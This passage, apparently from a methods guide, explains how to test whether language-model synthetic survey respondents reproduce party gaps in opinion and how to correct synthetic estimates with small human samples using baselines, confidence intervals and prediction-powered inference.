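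In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) separated models' errors into random variation between draws and a systematic part, using six models and survey questions from 12 countries. Further draws could remove only the random variation, which on questions with ordered answers made up 9% of the squared error for one model and about 1% or less for the other five.

Adding models helps little because they make many of the same mistakes. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the study of party gaps described earlier, expresses a model's accuracy as the size of the human sample that would be equally accurate. Across 961 questions, the best of sixteen models was as accurate as a sample of 23 respondents. The most favorable weighting of all sixteen was only as accurate as a sample of 25, but would have matched a sample of 207 if the models' errors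 had been unrelated.

Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Disagreement is more useful for spotting errors, especially in estimates of gaps. Zerhoudi paired accurate estimates with inaccurate ones. The models disagreed more about the inaccurate estimate in 87% of pairs when the estimates were differences between two countries, but in only 71% when they were figures for a single country. One reason is that errors common to both countries cancel when one figure is subtracted from the other. The same happens with errors common to both parties in a party gap, though Zerhoudi did not test parties.

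### Results from four and ten issues

A model that guessed the direction of each party gap at random would get all four right with probability (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625. Four correct directions out of four are therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even compared with guessing. Ten out of ten would be, because the probability of guessing all ten correctly is about 0.001.

The serious alternative explanation is that the model relies on party stereotypes, not that it guesses by coin flip. Stereotypes would give the right direction of the party difference on every issue of this kind, whether there were four or forty.

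Guessing is a more reasonable baseline for questions that have no obvious partisan answer. Most of the Baltimore questions were about everyday local matters, such as neighborhood businesses and opening windows. GPT-4.1 got the direction of the difference between conservatives and liberals right on 52% of 21 questions, about what guessing would achieve. This is only weak evidence against the model, because the real differences were tiny. Two halves of the human sample agreed poorly on the order of those differences (0.35), so even a perfect model would have scored low.

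Ranking four issues by the size of their party gaps is a slightly harder test. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so a random order has a 1/24 chance, or about 4%, of being entirely correct. Three other orders differ from the correct one by a single swap of neighboring issues, so the chance of doing at least that well is 4/24, or 17%. With four issues, only a perfect ranking is significant at the 5% level, and a single swap caused by sampling error in the human survey is enough to make the result nonsignificant.

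For an ordinary correlation r, researchers usually calculate an approximate confidence interval with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

With four issues, the standard error of z is 1. A correlation of 0.9 becomes a z of 1.47, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 3.43. Converted back to correlations, the interval is −0.45 to 0.998, which includes both a moderate negative relationship and a nearly perfect positive one. With ten issues, the interval for the same correlation is 0.62 to 0.98. The approximation is rough for such small samples, but four issues would be uninformative even with a better one.

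A researcher can also count passes and failures. If a model fails on a proportion f of all issues, it passes n randomly chosen ones with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at the one-sided 95% level, is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the model fails on none of four issues, the upper limit on its failure rate, f, is 53%, so it could still fail on about half of all issues. With no failures in ten issues, f is 26%. It takes 29 issues without a failure to bring f below 10%.

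### Famous issues that go together

These calculations assume that the researcher drew the issues at random and that success on one issue is independent of success on another. Neither assumption holds for the usual four issues.

Models are likely to do better on these four issues than on most because the four are so well known. Bang and colleagues found in their respondent-worth study that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 GSS questions, but only 13 to 79 on questions from the six other survey programs. They suspect that the model had memorized some of the GSS results. Someone who had tested it only on the GSS would have greatly overestimated its performance on the other surveys.

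A model's error can also be concentrated in a few questions. Half of the best model's total squared error came from the tenth of questions it did worst on. A researcher who drew four questions at random would miss that tenth entirely 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and one who drew ten would miss it 35% of the time. Choosing famous issues probably makes missing it more likely.

The four issues also lie on the same liberal-conservative dimension. A model that knows which party is the liberal one has most of what it needs for all of them, so a pass on guns makes a pass on abortion more likely. If the results on any two issues have a correlation of c, then n issues carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

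n / [1 + (n − 1) × c]

If a model's errors on different issues have a correlation of 0.5, four issues count as 1.6 independent issues and ten count as 1.8. Adding more issues of the same kind could never bring the total above 2. The 0.5 is invented, and four issues are too few to estimate the real correlation well, but related questions show that it can be strong. When Bang and colleagues gave models the real answer to one question from a set, such as one politician's favorability rating, the strongest models became more than five times as accurate on the others, measured by the equivalent number of survey respondents. This works because a model makes similar mistakes across the set.

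### How much a pass should change a belief

The value of a test item depends on how often each kind of model would pass it. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | faithful) / P(pass | stereotyping)

A failure multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two failure rates. In this invented example, a model passes the easy item if it gets only the direction of the party gap on abortion right. The hard item has a small party gap that a stereotype would exaggerate.

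| Item | Faithful models that pass | Stereotyping models that pass | Effect of a pass on the odds | Effect of a failure on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | × 1.06 | × 0.5 |
| Hard | 90% | 20% | × 4.5 | × 0.125 |

If someone starts out 50% confident that the model is faithful, a pass on the easy item raises that to 51%, and a pass on the hard item raises it to 82%. Ten easy passes would raise it only to 63%, and that assumes the items are independent, which they are not. Adding easy items is therefore a poor substitute for including a hard one.

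Experiments provide a real example of an easy item. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 published studies. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. If both figures applied to the same model, a significant synthetic effect would be no evidence that the real effect exists.

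The example leaves out models that pass the hard item only because they memorized the published gap.

### Why one failure can outweigh several passes

In the example above, failing the hard item divides the odds that a model is faithful by eight. If the model had first passed ten easy items, the failure would lower the probability that it is faithful from 63% to 18%. The failure outweighs all ten passes because faithful models seldom fail the hard item and stereotyping models usually do.

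If a vendor claims that its synthetic gaps are always within 10 points of the human ones on major political issues, one clear exception disproves the claim, but no number of passes can prove it. A weaker claim, such as being within 10 points on most issues, can still be true after one exception, so the claim has to be specific before anyone can say what a failure means.

The failure also has to be clear. Zerhoudi's rule for judging this uses a tolerance chosen in advance and the standard error of the measured error:

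- supported: |error| + 1.96 × SE is no more than the tolerance;
- contradicted: |error| − 1.96 × SE is more than the tolerance;
- unresolved: anything else.

With a tolerance of 10 points and a standard error of 3.7, a gap error of 2 points counts as supported and one of 18 points as contradicted. An error of 12 points is unresolved, because the true error could be from about 5 to 19 points. Zerhoudi applied the rule to 14,388 differences between countries and found 20% supported, 32% contradicted and 48% unresolved. Those differences came from only 60 questions, so Zerhoudi calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions rather than treating each difference as a separate case.

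A clear failure can also come from the answer format, the question wording or the definition of party, so researchers should check these first. They should check a pass just as carefully, though they have less reason to look for mistakes when they get the result they hoped for.

### Simple baselines

A synthetic gap is useful only if it is more accurate than a trivial estimate, such as one that assumes the same gap on every issue. The table shows predictions for four human gaps, each made by averaging the other three, using figures from Pew, Gallup and AP-NORC.

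| Issue | Human gap | Average of the other three | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal abortion | 48 | 45.3 | 2.7 |
| Stricter laws on gun sales | 64 | 40.0 | 24.0 |
| Immigration at its present level | 36 | 49.3 | 13.3 |
| Reducing income differences | 36 | 49.3 | 13.3 |

A baseline that uses no information about any of the issues has an average error of 13.3 points. A model with an average error of 12 points on these four issues would barely beat it. Adding background checks, where the gap is about 10 points, would raise the baseline's average error to 17 points, so a good model could beat it by a wider margin.

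Last year's gap is usually a much harder baseline to beat, so synthetic respondents add little where a recent survey exists. Pew's 2024 figures on abortion would have missed the 2026 gap by only about five points. In the respondent-worth study, 44 weekly poll questions appeared again within five weeks, and the earlier result was worth 286 respondents, compared with 18 to 86 for the models. Even after a year, 44 repeated questions in the Baltimore survey kept almost the same order (a correlation of 0.98).

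Models can do better than simple rules on new questions, which have no previous result. Bafna and colleagues tried two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers. The baselines' rankings of the 22 new questions had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19 with the human ranking, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4.1.

Another baseline assumes that the parties don't differ. Bang and colleagues tested this across twenty groups defined by party, ideology, 2024 vote and demographics, using a poll's overall result as the prediction for every group. This was as accurate as surveying 15 people from the group. The equivalent for eleven GPT and Claude models ranged from 6 to 27 people, so some did worse than assuming no group differences. For men and women, whose opinions are usually close, the overall result was as accurate as surveying 179 people, and the best model was only as accurate as surveying 34.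 On questions with a small party gap, a model can easily do worse than assuming no gap.

Simple baselines also match or beat language models on other kinds of data. In Wang's European study, the average of neighboring countries had an error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the model, and was more accurate on 41 of 42 questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a table that looks up the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On ten GSS questions, no model predicted individual answers better than the table. The models also far overstated the influence of political views on some subjects. These views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the synthetic answers.

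### Asking more questions about each issue

If researchers can't find more issues, they can ask more questions about the ones they have. Ten questions about guns show whether an error comes from one awkward wording or affects the whole subject, but they still cover only one issue.

To see why, split the variation in a model's errors into two parts. Errors on whole issues have a standard deviation of a, and errors on individual questions within an issue have one of b. With n issues and k questions on each, and ignoring sampling error, the standard error of the average is

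SE = √[ a²/n + b²/(n × k) ]

If a is 10 points and b is 11.2 (both invented values), asking one question on each of four issues gives a standard error of 7.5 points. Asking ten questions on each reduces it to 5.3, but adding more questions on those four issues could never bring it below 5. Spreading the same 40 questions over ten issues gives 3.6 points, and over 40 issues gives 2.4.

Partial pooling uses this structure to estimate the error on each issue. It combines the issue's own average error with the average over all issues, and gives the issue's own figure a weight of

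w = a² / (a² + b²/k)

Suppose the average error over all issues is 12 points, and a single question about guns has an error of 25. The weight on the gun result is 100/225, or 0.44, so the estimated error for guns as a whole is about 18 points. If ten gun questions had an average error of 25, the weight would be 0.89 and the estimate would be about 24. This weighting limits the influence of a single question while still letting the estimates differ by issue.

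The method works poorly with four issues because the weight depends on a, the standard deviation of the issues' average errors. Even if the researcher knew those averages exactly, a 95% interval for a based on four issues would run from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. If the estimate were 10 points, the true value could be 6 or 37. With one gun question, the estimated error for guns would be 15 points if a were 6 and 24 points if a were 37. The answer would therefore depend heavily on what the researcher assumed about a beforehand. With ten issues, the interval would narrow to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

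### Predicting an untested issue

Hullman and colleagues call it "validate-then-simulate" when researchers test a model on questions that have human data and then trust it on related questions that lack it. They point out that even a close match on the tested questions provides no statistical guarantee for the untested ones. They consider the approach useful for exploring ideas, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

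Leaving out one issue at a time tests how well a method predicts party gaps on new issues. With four issues, the researcher uses three to choose a prompt or estimate a correction, predicts the gap on the fourth, and repeats this until each issue has been left out once. The researcher must leave out all questions about an issue together. Otherwise, a question about background checks could help predict one about licensing gun owners, and the method would seem more accurate than it is.

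A correction can transfer badly between subjects. Zerhoudi estimated the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for five other countries. When the correction came from the same question, the average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. When it came from a different question, the error rose to 24.6. Similarly, subtracting the average error on abortion, guns and immigration from the estimated party gap on welfare could make that estimate less accurate. Leaving welfare out of the correction and then testing on it would reveal this, but four such tests would be weak evidence about a fifth issue, particularly one less partisan than all four.

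Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, turn past errors into an interval for a new question. A simple version works as follows:

1. Measure the model's error on each past question that has human data.
2. Sort the errors from lowest to highest.
3. Drop the most extreme errors at each end, depending on the confidence level.
4. Adjust the new synthetic estimate by the lowest and highest errors that remain.

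The method requires exchangeability, meaning that the new question could just as well have been any of the past ones. If so, the new error is equally likely to take any place when all the errors are ranked. With four past issues there are five places, and two of them, the lowest and the highest, are outside the range of the past errors. That range therefore gives only a 60% interval. With ten issues it gives 82%, and a 95% interval needs at least 39. With fewer than 39, the only interval with a 95% guarantee is infinitely wide.

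Huang and colleagues use a different method with a similar limit. They choose the number of synthetic answers so that the resulting intervals cover the human result on almost all of a set of past questions. For a 95% interval, they allow misses on at most 2.5% of those questions, which means no misses if there are fewer than 40.

Where data are plentiful, these intervals show how uncertain synthetic estimates are. Tan and Zrnic used GPT-3.5's errors on 33 average ratings from the 2016 ANES, such as how warmly Republicans felt toward Muslims, to build intervals for the same ratings in 2020. When they instead treated GPT-3.5's answers as real survey responses, the intervals contained the true average only 3% of the time. The intervals based on the 2016 errors contained it 97% of the time, but they were typically 30 points wide on a 100-point scale.

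They also had GPT-4o estimate presidential approval in each party. The model put approval too high in the president's own party and too low in the other, so it overstated the gap between them. The new intervals contained both true figures in all 48 cases, but their average widths were 44 points for one party and 20 for the other. An interval for the gap built from those two would be 64 points wide, which is too wide for most purposes.

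Neither test involved a new issue. The 48 approval cases came from one question asked in 12 surveys and four regions, and the ANES ratings covered the same groups in both years. Exchangeability is plausible in these tests because the questions hardly changed. It is much less plausible between four famous issues and a new one, such as a zoning proposal. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies to new questions on average, not to any particular one.

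### Wording for an honest report

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that a model's general ability doesn't guarantee validity, so researchers must establish it for the specific procedure and use. A report on a party check should therefore name the model version and prompt, explain how the researcher chose the issues, and give the result for each issue alongside a simple baseline.

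Suppose a model's gaps are 52 points on abortion, 80 on guns, 31 on immigration and 57 on income differences, while the human gaps are 48, 64, 36 and 36. Each error has a standard error of 3.7 points. It would be tempting to write that the model "captures partisan differences in American public opinion." A more accurate version would be:

We tested one version of one model, with one prompt, on four issues. We chose issues with good survey data, so they are better known and more partisan than most. The synthetic gap had the right direction on all four, but a simple party stereotype would have predicted the directions equally well. The average error was 11.5 points, compared with 13.3 for a rule that predicts each gap from the other three. With a tolerance of 10 points, the model failed on income differences, and the results on the other three were inconclusive. It exaggerated the gaps by 9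 points on average, but with only four issues, the 95% interval runs from −10 to 28 points. We do not know how accurate the model would be on other issues.

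## Correcting a synthetic gap with a small human survey

When no survey has asked about an issue, researchers have no party gap among real respondents to compare with the synthetic one, and a model's accuracy on a few other issues is too uncertain a guide to its accuracy on this one. But if they can survey a few hundred people, they can use the answers to correct the synthetic ones. This method, called rectification, estimates the model's average error for each party and removes it.

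### Rectification step by step

The researcher needs two sets of people. One is the small human survey, which has to record party and the other traits used in the persona prompt. The other is a much larger set of descriptions of Democrats and Republicans, who don't need to have answered the new question. The Cooperative Election Study could supply these. The researcher then does the following for each party:

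1. Generate a synthetic answer for everyone in the large set, and average these answers.
2. Generate a synthetic answer for each person in the small survey with the same model and prompt, without showing the model the person's real answer.
3. Subtract each person's synthetic answer from the real one, and average the differences.
4. Add the result to the average from step 1.

As a formula, this is

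rectified share = (1/N) Σ f(X̃) + (1/n) Σ [Y − f(X)]

Y is a person's real answer, coded as 1 for support and 0 for anything else. f(X) is the synthetic answer for someone with traits X, and it can be a probability such as 0.85. The first sum covers the N people in the large set, and the second covers the n people in the survey.

Here is an example with invented percentages. A researcher asks 200 Democrats and 200 Republicans about a new cash allowance for parents of newborns, and generates synthetic answers for 10,000 more people in each party.

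| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers, large set | 88 | 22 | 66 |
| Synthetic answers, people surveyed | 87 | 23 | 64 |
| Human answers, people surveyed | 74 | 41 | 33 |
| Correction (human minus synthetic) | −13 | +18 | −31 |
| Rectified estimate | 75 | 40 | 35 |

The rectified gap of 35 points is close to the 33 points in the human survey and far from the 66 points in the synthetic sample. Rearranging the formula shows why:

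rectified share = human average + (synthetic average in the large set − synthetic average among people surveyed)

The model predicted slightly less support among the surveyed Democrats (87%) than among all Democrats (88%). This suggests that the survey happened to reach Democrats who were slightly less supportive than average, so the correction raises the Democratic figure from 74% to 75%. It lowers the Republican figure from 41% to 40%. The model therefore contributes only 2 points to the final gap.

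The variance of each party's rectified share is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

The variance of the gap is the sum of the two parties' variances, as in a purely human survey. Suppose the synthetic answers are probabilities with a standard deviation of 15 points within each party and a correlation of 0.3 with the real answers. The rectified gap then has a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the human survey alone. Both have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points.

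Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*, a general way to combine a few real measurements with many machine predictions. For averages, it follows the much older difference estimator from survey statistics, as Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*.

### When the correction saves interviews

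Giving the predictions full weight can make the estimate worse. Suppose the model in the example returns one yes-or-no answer per persona, drawn with the same probabilities. Each draw adds random noise, and the standard error of the rectified gap rises from 4.5 points to 5.6, so the researcher would get a better estimate by ignoring the model.

A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by multiplying the model's adjustment by a weight, λ (lambda):

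rectified share = human average + λ × (synthetic average in the large set − synthetic average among people surveyed)

With λ at 0, the result is the human survey alone, and with λ at 1, it is the original correction. The best weight is the slope of a regression of real answers on synthetic ones, Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), usually limited to between 0 and 1. If the slope falls within those limits and the large set is big enough to ignore its sampling error, the variance is

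Var(Y) × (1 − r²)/n

where r is the correlation between real and synthetic answers. The survey is then as precise as one with n/(1 − r²) people.

| Correlation (r) | Gain in effective sample | 400 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 404 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 417 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 440 |
| 0.4 | 19% | 476 |
| 0.6 | 56% | 625 |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so it is small when the correlation is weak. The average correlation of 0.20 for Toubia's digital twins would give a gain of only 4%.

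Researchers can raise the correlation by using the model's probabilities instead of single answers. If the probabilities are accurate, drawing one answer from each squares the correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 falls to 0.16 and the gain falls from 19% to under 3%. Averaging many draws for the same persona recovers most of the loss.

### The correlation within each party

For a party gap, the correlation has to be measured separately among Democrats and Republicans. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, and a model predicts 80% for every Democrat and 40% for every Republican. If the parties are equal in size, the correlation across everyone is 0.41, which suggests a gain of 20%. But the prediction never varies within a party, so each party's synthetic average is the same in the large set as among the people surveyed. The adjustment is therefore zero, and the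 model adds nothing to the estimate of the gap.

The same model could improve the topline by correcting a survey that reached too many Democrats. But pollsters such as Pew already do this without a language model, by weighting their results by party.

To improve the estimate of the gap, a model has to predict which Republicans support the policy and which oppose it. Models that rely on party stereotypes are poorly suited to this. Personas that include a respondent's ideology or earlier answers may help, because these vary within a party.

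So far, the weighted correction has helped only modestly on political questions. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, tested it on 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, on subjects such as abortion, guns and immigration. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered for each respondent from a persona that included party registration. With about 38 human answers per question, the correction reduced the average squared error by only 1.5%. The best weight was zero on 40 of the questions, including the 2024 presidential vote, for which the model gave nearly the same answer for everyone.

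Wei and Zhu used 37 questions from the 2022 GSS, including ones on abortion, gun permits and government spending. For overall averages, the best language model setup, based on GPT-5, increased the effective sample size by 2.8%, compared with 7.5% for conventional statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the GSS. For differences by sex, age, education and race, each adjusted for the others, GPT-5's gains ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%. Wei and Zhu did not test party gaps or include party in the personas, but gains of a few percent are the best available guide to how much a party comparison might gain.

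A language model has an advantage over a conventional statistical model when the question is new, because it needs no earlier answers to that question. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers, about as good as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers. With only 100 training answers, the statistical model reached 0.33. The correlations would probably be lower for a new policy, because most political opinions are harder to predict from age and income than health is.

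### A test with 100 human answers

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, compared several ways of generating synthetic answers, with and without correction, using two surveys. In NHANES, a federal health survey, 8,500 people listed what they had eaten in the past day. The researchers also took two questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with 691 and 643 respondents. One asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents' at the same age, and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions.

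The team generated answers in four ways, using GPT-4o mini and three small open models. Two methods prompted the models with either a person's demographics or a persona written from their earlier answers. The other two trained the open models further, either on earlier answers from the same survey or on a separate collection of Pew questions. The team then corrected each result with 100 human answers, giving the model's answers either full weight or the weight that minimized the estimated variance.

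The table shows the average error across the three questions, as a percentage of the true value.

| Synthetic method | No correction | Full weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics in the prompt | 55.6 | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Persona from earlier answers | 50.8 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Training on the same survey | 34.7 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Training on other Pew questions | 86.2 | 19.1 | 3.5 |

Correction makes these synthetic estimates far more accurate, but it is less clear that adding the synthetic answers made the human estimates more accurate. The "bias" that Krsteski and colleagues report is an absolute error, which includes random sampling error, and they don't report it for the 100 human answers alone.

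The small gains in effective sample size suggest that nearly all the precision of the corrected estimates came from the human answers. With the best weight, the gains were 1.0% to 5.6% on the Pew questions and at most 14.2% on diet. A 14% gain reduces a typical error by only about 6%, so if the corrected estimate had an error of 4%, 100 people with no model would have had an error of around 4.3%. For the Supreme Court question, the average weight on the model was only 0.05, which made the corrected estimate almost identical to the human average. With full weight on the model, every method gave less precise results than the human answers alone.

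The Supreme Court question is the most relevant one for party gaps. Party had a correlation of 0.51 with people's answers, so a simple prediction based on party could have increased the effective sample size for the overall average by about 34%. The largest increase from any language model was 6.5%. However, the party-based prediction would not have helped estimate the gap between the parties.

These were small or older models. GPT-4o mini, probably the strongest of the four, had the largest gains, reaching 15.7% on standard of living with personas based on earlier answers. A current model might do better, although Wei and Zhu's results with GPT-5 suggest that the improvement on opinion questions would be limited.

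### Dividing the human answers between uses

An ordinary correction can't use the human answers that trained the model. A model tends to fit those answers unusually well, so they would make its errors look too small.

Krsteski and colleagues tested different ways of splitting 1,000 human answers to the diet question between training and correction. The error was lowest when 20% went to training and 80% to correction. Using 60% to 80% for correction gave the best balance of error and precision, and they recommend using most of the answers for correction. If the goal is a model that can answer follow-up questions, they recommend using all the answers for training.

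A researcher who only wants the party gap may be better off not training at all. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, show when a split produces a more precise average than the plain human survey. With s of n answers used for training, and unlimited synthetic data, the condition is

R² > s/n

where R² is the share of the variation in real answers that the trained model explains. If a researcher uses 100 of 400 answers for training, the model has to explain more than 25% of the variation, which requires a correlation above 0.5. For a gap, it has to do this within the parties.

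The diet experiment probably fell well short of this condition. The reported gains in effective sample size averaged between 0.3% and 1.2% across the ranges of splits the team compared. These gains are almost certainly measured against the answers left for correction, since otherwise the model would have had to explain most of the variation in people's diets. If so, 800 answers with a 0.3% gain count as about 802, fewer than the 1,000 the team started with.

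Training the model on some of the human answers can help when its input contains a lot of information about the answer. Ye and colleagues predicted critics' ratings of wines from their written reviews, and needed 48% to 54% fewer human ratings for the same accuracy. With 10,000 ratings, it was best to use about 10% for training. A persona contains much less information about someone's view of a policy than a review does about a critic's rating. Training on large existing surveys may still improve estimates of party opinion, and it uses none of the new answers.

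*Cross-fitting* lets the researcher use each human answer both to train a model and to measure its error. The researcher divides the answers into, say, five groups, trains a model on four and predicts the fifth, then repeats this for each group, so that no model predicts an answer it was trained on. This takes more computing, and with only a few hundred answers, each model still has little training data.

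The researcher also has to decide how many people to ask from each party. The gap is most precise when each party's sample is proportional to the standard deviation of what remains after correction:

n_D / n_R = √[Var(Y_D − λ_D f_D) / Var(Y_R − λ_R f_R)]

Suppose that 90% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans support a policy, and the model's answers don't make the estimate of the gap more precise. The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, so a survey of 400 people is most precise with 150 Democrats and 250 Republicans. This split lowers the variance of the estimated gap by about 6% compared with 200 of each, the same reduction as from a model whose answers have a correlation of 0.24 with real answers within each party. The researcher needs a rough idea of each party's support beforehand, but a bad guess makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

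Ye and Yoganarasimhan apply the same rule to surveys with many questions, collecting more answers where the model helps least. On the Cooperative Election Study, this reduced squared error by 10.5% rather than 1.5%. Part of the improvement came from the rule also collecting more answers to questions that counted more in the overall score.

### What the correction leaves unfixed

Rectification changes the estimate for a party but not the synthetic answers themselves. In the cash allowance example, it raises estimated Republican support from 22% to 40% without identifying which synthetic Republicans should have said yes. Anyone studying how views on the allowance relate to views on abortion would still be using the original, distorted answers. Krsteski and colleagues found that even their best method misestimated an individual's daily food intake by an average of 815 calories, compared with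 an average intake of 1,766.

The correction also has to be calculated separately for each group being compared. Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to their diet data, and the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% among women. An overall correction does not change a party gap, because it adds the same number of points to both parties. In the example, the gap would stay at 66. Someone who wants to estimate the party gap among women needs enough Democratic and Republican women in the human survey to correct each group separately.

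A correction for one question may worsen the estimate for another, as Zerhoudi's comparison of countries showed. The human survey and the large set also have to represent the same population and define party in the same way. If the survey asked people their party but the large set used party predicted from census data, the "Republicans" in the two sets would be different kinds of people, and the adjustment would add that difference to the estimate.

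The corrected estimate inherits any bias in the human survey, whether from who took part or how the question was worded, no matter how many synthetic answers the researcher adds. Survey weights can reduce some of these problems, but only if the correction also uses them. Wei and Zhu treated a large health survey as the whole population and repeatedly drew 10% samples from it. When they ignored the weights, the corrected estimates were off by up to 0.104 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for uncorrected predictions and 0.006 for a properly weighted correction.

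### Comparison with reporting the human survey alone

A fair sample of a few hundred people already gives an unbiased estimate of the gap, so using the model is worthwhile only if it makes that estimate precise enough to justify the extra work. At a within-party correlation of 0.2, a survey of 400 gains the equivalent of 17 interviews. If interviews cost $30 each, that gain is worth about $500, which has to cover the synthetic answers and the time spent preparing them. At a correlation of 0.6, the gain would be 225 interviews, worth $6,750.

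In very small surveys, even the weighted correction can do slightly worse than the human average, because the researcher estimates the best weight from the same few answers. If the answers followed a normal distribution, the correction would do better only when the correlation exceeded about 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for n = 50 people in a party and 0.07 for n = 200. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no universal minimum sample size, because the number needed depends on factors such as the response rate, how much answers vary and the subgroup of interest.

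Once the human answers are in, a researcher can calculate the correlation within each party and report the survey alone if the correlation is close to zero. If it is high enough to matter, it makes sense to publish both the human gap and the corrected one, with their margins of error. Either way, the interviews also help check the model. In the example, they show that the synthetic gap was about 31 points too wide, give or take 9, which adds an issue to the few on which researchers can test the model.
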